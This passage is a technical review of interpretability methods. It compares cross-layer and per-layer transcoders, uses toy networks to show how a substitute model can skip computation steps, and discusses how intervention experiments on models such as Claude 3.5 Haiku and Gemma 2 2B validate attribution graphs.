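In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) found a similar problem with published SAE features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B. Strongly amplifying the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent. In a separate test, setting the feature to a high value within its normal range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A strong intervention can therefore greatly overstate a feature's normal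 role. The result doesn't refute the Haiku account, because that account involves groups of features and these tests changed single features at one position.

Other models may also have a different default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Parts of the network that favour answering acted in earlier layers, and parts that favour declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. In Haiku, knowledge seems to suppress a default refusal, whereas in these models a late refusal signal has to overcome a tendency to answer. The questions also differed. Many were unanswerable because a document was missing or no definite answer existed, not because a name was unfamiliar.

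*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looked for features that distinguish refusals from confident wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Refusals had a clear feature, linked to their opening words. Activating it on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly made the start of a refusal the most likely first word every time. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, which seemed to occur when the model answered as usual without knowing the fact. If that is right, a graph of a wrong answer would have no node for making something up, and the most informative feature would be the refusal feature, which is inactive.

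## Same output, different mechanism

An attribution graph leaves out error nodes, frozen attention and inactive features. A graph without any of these gaps could still be wrong, because the substitute may compute the right result through steps that the original model doesn't take. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the substitute takes the same steps as the original, whereas accuracy concerns only the results.

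Suppose two programs multiply 6 by 7. One looks up the answer in a table, and the other adds 7 six times, keeping a running total. They agree on every pair of numbers in the table, so comparing their answers on those pairs can't distinguish them, but changing an intermediate value can. If someone adds 1 to the running total halfway through, the second program outputs 43, whereas the first has no running total to change. Ameisen and colleagues likewise measure mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both the local replacement model and the original model and comparing how they respond.

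They also warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original, and could then make large errors on unusual inputs. A transcoder can therefore be readable and accurate on that text but still misrepresent how the original computes its outputs.

### A feature for one repeated example

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a very simple case. The note is informal and asks readers to treat its results as preliminary. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

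$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs easily finds the two ReLU units for each number. Olah then made about 5 percent of the inputs identical, using a point $p$ with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature for this point, which adds the following to the output:

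$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original network has no special unit for $p$. A dedicated feature lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty because it can handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that such features appeared when the product of the repetition and the sparsity penalty was large enough. The features for the first three numbers also stopped activating on $p$.

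A version with hand-chosen weights shows the consequences. It uses only the first three numbers, and only inputs that are zero or positive. The extra feature has $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. The feature for the first number is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, and the other two numbers have matching features.

| Input | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
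| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder matches the original exactly on the repeated point and on inputs with a single nonzero number, so its average error is tiny if nearly all the training data is of these two kinds. But it wrongly implies that the original's second output depends on the first input, and it fails completely when exactly two of the numbers are 1.

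Olah points out that this kind of divergence is limited because each transcoder must predict its layer's real output after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different method. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program. The toy case shows that some room remains even for a single layer, and a CLT has more because its features can write to layers far beyond the one they read from.

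### Two steps in the network, one in the graph

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The answer is true if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

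$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\
g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)
\end{aligned}$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

With $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, the first layer gives $e = 1$ and $g = 1$, while $f$ and $h$ are zero. The second layer then gives $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, which means true.

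The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four corrected the intermediate values when one of the XORs was false.

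For the input above, such a feature could be $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which is 1 on this input and 0 on the other fifteen. It writes 1 to $e$ and $g$ in the first layer and 1 to $i$ in the second. Erasing $e$ before the second layer reads it exposes the difference:

| | $e$ | $g$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original network with $e$ erased | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CLT's prediction with $e$ erased | 0 | 1 | 1 |

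The answer changes from true to false in the original model but stays the same in the CLT, where nothing takes $e$ as input. A graph built from this CLT would have perfect replacement and completeness scores because it contains no error, but it would lack the second step.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept both steps. A first-layer PLT feature can't write to the second layer, so the second-layer features had to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and compute the answer from them.

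The CLT gives the right answer for all 16 inputs the network was built for, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict those answers. But circuit tracing is supposed to show how the network gets its answers, and the lookup table can also fail on new inputs. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, the original network gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, whereas the lookup feature gives $2 + 1 - 3 = 0$.

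### Why training favours the shortcut

On the input above, the two-step account needs three active features, one each for $e$, $g$ and $i$, while the lookup account needs one feature with an extra decoder vector for the second layer. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, such extra decoders add almost nothing to the usual sparsity penalties.

The penalty described earlier applies tanh to the product of a feature's activity, the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, and a constant. If this product is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.964. Adding a second decoder vector of equal length multiplies the concatenated length by $\sqrt{2}$, by Pythagoras's theorem, and raises the penalty to tanh(2.83), or 0.993. The extra decoder vector therefore adds 0.029, while a separate feature for the later layer would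 add another 0.964. A feature's penalty cannot exceed 1, however many layers it writes to.

The argument has a limit, because lookup tables grow quickly. To combine $n$ XORs instead of two, the original network would need $2n + 1$ neurons, but a lookup table of this kind would need $2^n$ features just for the inputs with a true answer. That is four features against five neurons for two XORs, but 1,024 against 21 for ten. Shortcuts should therefore be most common where a few familiar inputs make up most of the data, and larger dictionaries have room for more shortcuts.

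### Signs of skipping in real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers looked for side effects of skipping. They trained CLTs and PLTs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, averaging about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained jointly under otherwise matched conditions had similar numbers across layers.

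They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using published per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on several dozen prompts. In the PLT graphs, features from all depths contributed about equally to the top output. In the CLT graphs, nearly all contributions came from features in the first two layers. The transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

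This pattern fits skipping, but it could also arise without it. If the model detects a concept early and many later layers merely strengthen it, a CLT should represent the concept with an early feature, and early features would then dominate the graph.

Results for a larger model are more mixed. Zhuo and colleagues let their CLT for Qwen3-8B distribute a fixed total of 360 active features over 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. The third layer received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last received 0.9. They attribute both to early features that write to later layers while using little of the total. But layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, received the most, 14.4, and most of this CLT's activity was not in the first layers.

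Shabalin and Piotrowski found another hint in published CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron of the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this investigation preliminary. A feature could also bear little resemblance to any one neuron because it represents something many neurons compute together.

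### Two accounts of a software licence

A disagreement between the two kinds of transcoder can change how a researcher explains a model's output. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to much free software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability. The Boolean network researchers wanted to know whether the model had only memorized the phrase or also used its general knowledge of language.

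The PLT graph suggested that it used both. One group of late features promoted forms of the word "sell" and received input from features for software licences and the "and/or" construction. Another group promoted present-tense verbs in general and received input from the verbs earlier in the list. Together, the two groups favoured "sell" over both "selling" and other present-tense verbs. Some direct connections from words in the licence also looked like memorization.

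The CLT graph had a group of features that promoted "sell" but no counterpart to the general verb features. Its important features connected mainly to features in the first two layers. These early features detected particular words or were active almost everywhere. A researcher with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the phrase.

The researchers tested the verb features on 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of them and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features in the original model changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that Gemma uses something like these features on text where memorization of the MIT licence could not explain its behaviour.

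This example is weaker evidence for the general theory. Any dictionary misses some features, so this CLT may lack the verb features for reasons unrelated to its lightly penalized decoders. The researchers also concede that memorization might explain this phrase more accurately, with PLTs adding steps the model doesn't need. The two methods also often agree. Neuronpedia reports that groups that re-implemented attribution graphs, using both PLTs and CLTs, reproduced many of the original findings.

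### What a shorter path leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues regard shorter paths as one of the CLT's most important advantages. As noted earlier, paths in their analogy about capitals average 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. These averages weight each path by its influence, so if half the influence takes two steps and half takes four, the average is three. They include only paths that start at a token. Because long paths are more likely to end at an error node, the PLT figure probably understates how long the paths would be without errors.

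A shorter path has fewer links to interpret and fewer places to break, but whether it is faithful depends on what the CLT removed. Combining several layers into one feature loses little if they independently add to the same direction. If one layer computes a value that the next turns into something else, as in the Boolean network, combining them removes a step of the computation. An intervention that breaks the connection between the layers can distinguish these cases, because it should destroy the behaviour only in the second case.

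For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges the long chain of Copenhagen features, which may remove only repetition. But in the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the following layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop, so it may leave out part of the model's mechanism.

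If the original model has the loop, suppressing "Denmark" in a middle layer should weaken "Copenhagen" in later layers, an effect the CLT would not predict. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the loop exists in the original model, but they leave open whether it does. PLTs are also substitutes, so a loop in their graph is a hypothesis about the original model.

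The number of steps in a CLT graph can't show how many steps the model takes. If a graph goes straight from question to answer, the model may have memorized the answer, or the CLT may have skipped an intermediate step that the model takes. An intermediate feature that does appear is more informative, because the sparsity penalty discourages including it, but it still needs to be confirmed in the original model.

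### Would another dictionary give the same circuit?

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. When they trained two dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the model's activity rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

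Transcoders have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features with a close match in the other transcoder. Transcoders with about 32,000 features had 9,800 matches, while those with a million had 22,000, only about 2 percent of their features. Many of the matches were what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely follow a single neuron of the original MLP. These made up 7,600 of the 9,800 matches in the smaller transcoders and 10,500 of the 22,000 in the larger ones.

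Different features do not necessarily mean different circuits, because two dictionaries might divide the same computation in different ways. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested this with SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Li's graph records how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. Li tried to reconstruct one training run's graph from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than an empty graph.

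| What Li compared | How features could correspond | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | One to one | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | As combinations of several features | 0.57 |
| Active features only, using all features of the other run | As combinations | 0.85 |
| Active features only, using only active features of the other run | As combinations | 0.47 |

The third score suggests that much of the computation recurs from run to run but is spread over different units. The fourth score is closer to what researchers work with, since attribution graphs normally include only active features. Most of the drop from 0.85 to 0.47 came from features just below the cutoff for being active. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the drop.

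Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a similar conclusion for individual SAE features. The features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mattered less individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, however, they occupied regions of the activity space that did recur, like different sets of axes for the same region.

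None of these experiments compared full attribution graphs from retrained CLTs, so it is still unknown how well the published circuits would survive retraining. The results suggest that a claim such as "the model represents Texas on the way to Austin" is more likely to survive than a claim about one particular feature. Grouping features into supernodes may help. Repeating an analysis with a second dictionary would test a circuit directly, although two dictionaries with the same bias could produce the same wrong circuit.

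### Matching how a layer responds

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to react to small changes as the original does. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. At the repeated point $p$ in the absolute-value example, and for the three numbers that matter, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

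The second matrix is for the hand-set transcoder in the table above. Both models output (1, 1, 1) at this point, but in the original each output depends only on its own input. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the matrices, $\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$, to the training loss. Here the squared difference is 6, because each of the six wrong entries adds 1. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take too much compute, so Olah estimates the difference by multiplying both matrices by random vectors.

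In the toy case, this removed the special feature for $p$, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. The same idea might reveal the skipped step in the Boolean network, though Olah tested only the one-layer case. In the Boolean network, a small change in $e$ changes the original second layer's output by the same amount, but the CLT has no second-layer feature that could respond.

Olah also cautions that a transcoder might satisfy the new term with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would correct its Jacobian without making its mechanism more faithful. He adds that a perfect match might be undesirable, because if a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian includes effects of those other concepts that are unrelated to the current input.

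Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the original MLP in Gemma 3 4B using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. The similarity was only about 0.3. The features that resemble the original neurons reached about the same value alone, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. By this measure, nearly everything the transcoder got right about the layer's local behaviour came from the neuron-like features.

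Part of this gap is unavoidable. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas an MLP with thousands of neurons can respond to many more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose a substitute without this restriction:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x$$

A transcoder feature always writes along the same vector. Here each unit $t$ instead applies a matrix, $U_t V_t$, to the residual stream whenever it is active, so its output depends on what the stream contains. This could avoid some very narrow features that transcoders learn, such as the one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

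In a test on Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the new units matched the original's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. The transcoders' match got worse as they grew, so larger dictionaries may reconstruct more while becoming less faithful. But the new units are harder to use in a graph. They have no fixed output direction to interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues, who present the method as unfinished, could not find a clear role for all of them.

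*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a rare comparison on a test model whose true units are known. The transcoders' reconstruction error was only 1 percent, but the directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees. SAEs did worse on both counts, with an error of 3.8 percent and a similarity of 0.465. In this test, the transcoders' near-perfect reconstruction did not mean that they had found the right units.

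### Changing what the dictionary learns

A more direct response to step-skipping is to penalize a feature for each layer it writes to. The Boolean network study suggests adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. Writing to four layers would then count four times as much as writing to one, rather than twice as much. In an informal trial with Qwen-3, the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

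The tanh function may explain why. In the earlier example, when a feature gains a second decoder of equal length, the new rule raises the value before tanh from 2 to 4, and the penalty rises from 0.964 to 0.999. The second decoder now adds 0.035 to the penalty instead of 0.029, still far less than a new feature would add. A separate tanh for each layer would make a second decoder add as much as a new feature, but it would also make the CLT less likely to merge real repetition.

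Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and with it the compute needed for training. It would prevent a feature in the first layer from writing the final answer directly, but shortcuts within the window would still be possible.

Zhuo and colleagues replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed total number of active features. This improves reconstruction, but giving a feature an extra decoder still doesn't count toward that total. The method selects features partly by the combined length of their decoder vectors, so writing to more layers may even help a feature get selected.

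*fmxcoders* changes the design and training of crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary that represents several layers at once. In standard crosscoders, the decoder vectors spread evenly over the layers, but each feature's activity depends on only one or two layers on average. A feature's decoders therefore don't prove that the model computes something jointly over many layers. The new method builds every feature's weights from components shared across layers and hides random layers during training, which together roughly doubled a measure of how consistently a feature works across layers.

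Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialize each feature's encoder to the direction of a neuron in the original model, add a little noise, and then train as usual. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders were at least moderately similar to a neuron after training from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. The method ties the dictionary more closely to the original model's neurons, but a computation that uses many neurons together may still be hard to recover.

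### Tracing the original neurons

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organization Transluce, trace circuits directly through a model's MLP neurons, without a trained substitute. Because the neurons are part of the original model, there is no dictionary that could skip a layer or add a feature the model doesn't have, and the graph needs no error nodes for missing MLP output.

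Their method runs the original model's forward pass unchanged and simplifies the model only to calculate how much each neuron contributed. This simplification freezes attention, normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. A common function in these models, SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor that itself depends on the input. At an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. With the factor frozen at 0.88, halving the input to 1 would give an output of 0.88. The real output is 0.73, because the factor also falls. The scores are therefore approximations, and the graph's predictions can be wrong when researchers change several neurons at once.

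Arora and colleagues test a circuit by ablating everything outside it in the original model. Their "faithfulness" score is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains, which is different from mechanistic faithfulness. If the model favours the correct verb form by 4 points, by 0 with all neurons set to their average values, and by 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the score is 0.85. A high score shows that the selected neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that a researcher has correctly described the steps those neurons carry out.

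Tracing circuits through neurons makes the graph more complicated. To keep more than 80 percent of the preference in their grammar task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions. They say comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

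The two approaches use different units, but they overlap because some transcoder features closely follow a neuron. In the last third of the layers, these neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. In one arithmetic task, removing the contributions of the transcoder features that match known addition neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Researchers can check a neuron feature against the neuron it follows in the original model. They can do this less often in early layers, where at most a third of the nodes were neuron features, and the check is little help with the narrow or distributed concepts that transcoders were meant to capture.

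## What intervention experiments can confirm

Most transcoder features have no matching neuron to check them against, so the main test of an attribution graph is to change a feature's contribution inside the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. *DifFRACT* explains that running this test in the local replacement model would be pointless, because the graph describes that model and would match it by definition.

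Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that intervention experiments are partly independent of the substitute. Researchers measure the effect in the original model's output, so a transcoder that misrepresents the original would tend to predict effects that don't occur. The experiments are not fully independent because the features researchers change still come from the transcoder.

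### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the attention weights, MLP outputs and feature activities.
2. Choose a feature, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activity, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate a new MLP output in advance.
4. Run the original model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values and the attention weights fixed at their recorded values. After the range, the original MLPs compute their outputs as usual.
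5. Compare the output probabilities and the activities of later features with those of the first run.

If the MLP in layer $\ell$ wrote $y^{\ell}$, and the feature has activity $a$ and writes along $d^{\ell}$, the new output is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a\,d^{\ell}$$

Setting $M$ to 0 ablates the feature. In many of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues set it to −1, which reverses the feature's contribution and changes the MLP output twice as much as ablation does.

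Calculating the outputs in advance avoids counting an effect twice. Suppose a cross-layer feature writes one unit to layer 1 and one to layer 2, because in the original model the second MLP copies what the first one wrote. Subtracting the unit at layer 1 stops the second MLP from writing anything. Subtracting another unit at layer 2 would bring that layer's output to −1, so the total change would be −3 instead of −2.

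The drawback is that no MLP inside the range can respond to the change. In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups such as "say DA_", which lie in layer 13 and beyond. If the range covers those layers, the groups' outputs stay at their old values and much of the effect disappears. If it covers every layer, the experiment doesn't test how the original MLPs respond.

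### Effects that come free

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of token X. If A has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to B, it adds 2 to B's input. Reversing A's sign changes that to −2, so B's input falls by 4. This follows from multiplying the same vectors that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment with attention frozen is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, and is certain to do so if the intervention's layer range ends at the layer where B reads.

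The effect on C is a real test because B is not part of the original model. For C to fall, the original MLPs must respond to the change in their input roughly as B does, by writing less along B's output direction. They may not do so if B is an artifact of the transcoder.

| Predicted effect of suppressing A | What transmits it | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| B falls | A's output vector, frozen attention and B's input vector | Almost nothing, because the setup nearly forces it |
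| C falls, with no direct edge from A | The original MLPs between A and C | The original has something like the step through B |
| X falls, with no direct edge from A | The original MLPs all the way to the output | The chain affects the answer |

If A also has a direct edge to C or X, the experiment's setup also guarantees part of that effect. Researchers can avoid some of this by letting attention patterns change in response to the intervention. Birardi and Paulo did this in their swaps between US states, and they therefore consider a success stronger evidence.

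A graph also predicts which features an intervention should barely affect. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph shows one path to "basketball" from "sport" and another from "Michael Jordan". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features on either path, the logit of "basketball" changed a lot, but the features on the other path changed much less. This supports two parallel paths over a single chain, whereas a drop in the logit alone would not distinguish between them.

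### How well graphs predict effects overall

To measure how often such predictions hold beyond individual successes, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, each over a fixed range of three layers, and measured the resulting changes in later features. The changes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' influence scores. This statistic compares how the two measures rank pairs of features, and is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

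The test doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, and it doesn't require the graph to predict their size. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, since influence includes direct edges. Still, Ameisen and colleagues report few pairs with high influence and no effect, or with low influence and a large effect.

They also measured how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence over all paths predicted this change better than its direct edges to the output did, and direct edges predicted it better than the feature's activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which examined how a model detects that researchers are steering it, gives an extreme example of how direct edges can mislead. Ablating the 200 transcoder features that most directly promoted the answer "Yes" did not measurably change how often the model detected the steering,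 but ablating fewer than 200 features that directly opposed "Yes" cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

*DifFRACT* repeated the influence test in an image generator, using 86 graphs from its own case studies. It ablated the 30 most influential features of each graph one at a time in the original model. The median Spearman correlation between predicted influence and real effect was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The strongest effects generally matched the predictions well, but among weaker effects, two pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in their real effect.

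A more demanding test compares the two models' entire responses. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, then subtracted each model's unperturbed activity. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two vectors of length 1 at that angle have a squared difference of

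$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

After one layer, the two models' responses were probably similar in size but noticeably different in direction. The differences grew substantially from layer to layer, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps normalization fixed, whereas the original adjusts it. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had similar results for direction.

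These figures seem to conflict with the many successful case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies test something easier, such as whether a group of features rises or falls. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse and say their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation but much worse many layers after it. Long chains therefore need tests of their intermediate steps as well as the final output. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues had found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs.

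### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Its graph shows several parallel paths. One computes the last digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of their features responds to sums near 92. Together, all these paths activate features for sums ending in 95.

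Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 + 9" feature a lookup-table feature, and simple algebra explains why the model needs such a step. Suppose a feature's input, $h$, is the sum of a contribution from each number. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose each number contributes separately to a feature's input. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total, so at least one of them would also be positive, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. No single feature can therefore detect the sum directly from the two numbers. The same limit applies to a single neuron in the original model, so we have a reason, independent of the transcoder, to expect an intermediate step there too.

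Ameisen and colleagues then reversed each group of features in turn. Reversing the "ends in 6" group suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit did not change, and the 8 is the last digit the model would get by adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 is 18. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model output 91.

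| Suppressed group | Answer if the remaining digit counts twice | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 92 | 91 |

Both results support the separation of the two paths, since the last digit changed and the tens digit did not. The idea that the remaining digit counts twice correctly predicted only one of the two answers. If each intervention had simply replaced the 5 with one of the nine other digits at random, the chance of at least one correct prediction would have been about 21 percent. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

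Other interventions supported the separation. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Reversing the "6 + 9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

Even in this setting, the researchers mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts. For instance, they mistook the "6 + 9" feature described earlier for a detector of any sum ending in 5. They also struggled to distinguish features that represent rough size at different scales, and to tell whether a feature responds to only a few numbers or just seems to because those numbers are common in the text.

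Interventions on this prompt could not have revealed the mistake about the "6 + 9" feature, because suppressing the feature should disturb the last digit of 36 + 59 under either label. An intervention tests what a feature does on a particular prompt, while a label also describes what it does on every other prompt.

### Strong interventions

To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often used an activity well above its usual level. Such extreme values can put the model into a state it never enters on its own, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Che and Li's experiment with the "unknown entity" feature showed how large the difference can be.

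Ameisen and colleagues reply that an intervention has to overcompensate because it captures only part of a mechanism. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, while a factor of −5 had a visible one. This group affects the answer only indirectly and contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's personas, similarly reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, presumably because other features carried the same information. The paper therefore uses steering, but acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range and that the steering strength it uses is a convention.

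This reply explains why weak interventions can fail even when the graph is right. But a successful strong intervention, such as one with a factor of −5, shows only that the model can respond to that direction. Researchers would need smaller changes to learn how much the direction usually matters.

However, a stronger intervention doesn't always produce the desired result. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect Gemma 2 2B from one answer to another, the factors that worked clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Factors of 50, 100 and 200 all failed on 80 pairs that had narrowly failed at 20. The model tended to repeat a single common token instead.

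### Choosing the layer with the largest effect

Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Any such search raises the chance of a false success. If a useless intervention had a 5 percent chance of passing at each of 17 independent layers, it would have a 58 percent chance of passing at least once. Effects at neighbouring layers are related, so the real risk is smaller. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) raises the same concern about circuit research in general, because researchers often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, which makes ordinary estimates misleading.

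Varying the layer makes sense because no single range captures a cross-layer feature's whole effect. The graph can also help choose the layer. For "Analytics", Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range grew. A curve with that shape would be better evidence than its highest point. The study behind the 0.72 correlation avoided the problem by using the same three-layer rule for every feature.

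### Testing groups instead of single features

Most of the case studies change whole supernodes, so a successful intervention doesn't show that each feature in the supernode plays the role its label suggests. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example from Anthropic's models. Two features that respond to the word "green" and related contexts were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. They had similar example texts and promoted similar tokens, but suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

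The second feature's connections to later features suggested that it concerned the numerical colour codes used in programming. Goel and colleagues tested this by asking the model for the code for green. Suppressing the feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A researcher who suppressed the two "green" features as a group would have seen the expected change on the grass prompt and might have concluded that both caused it.

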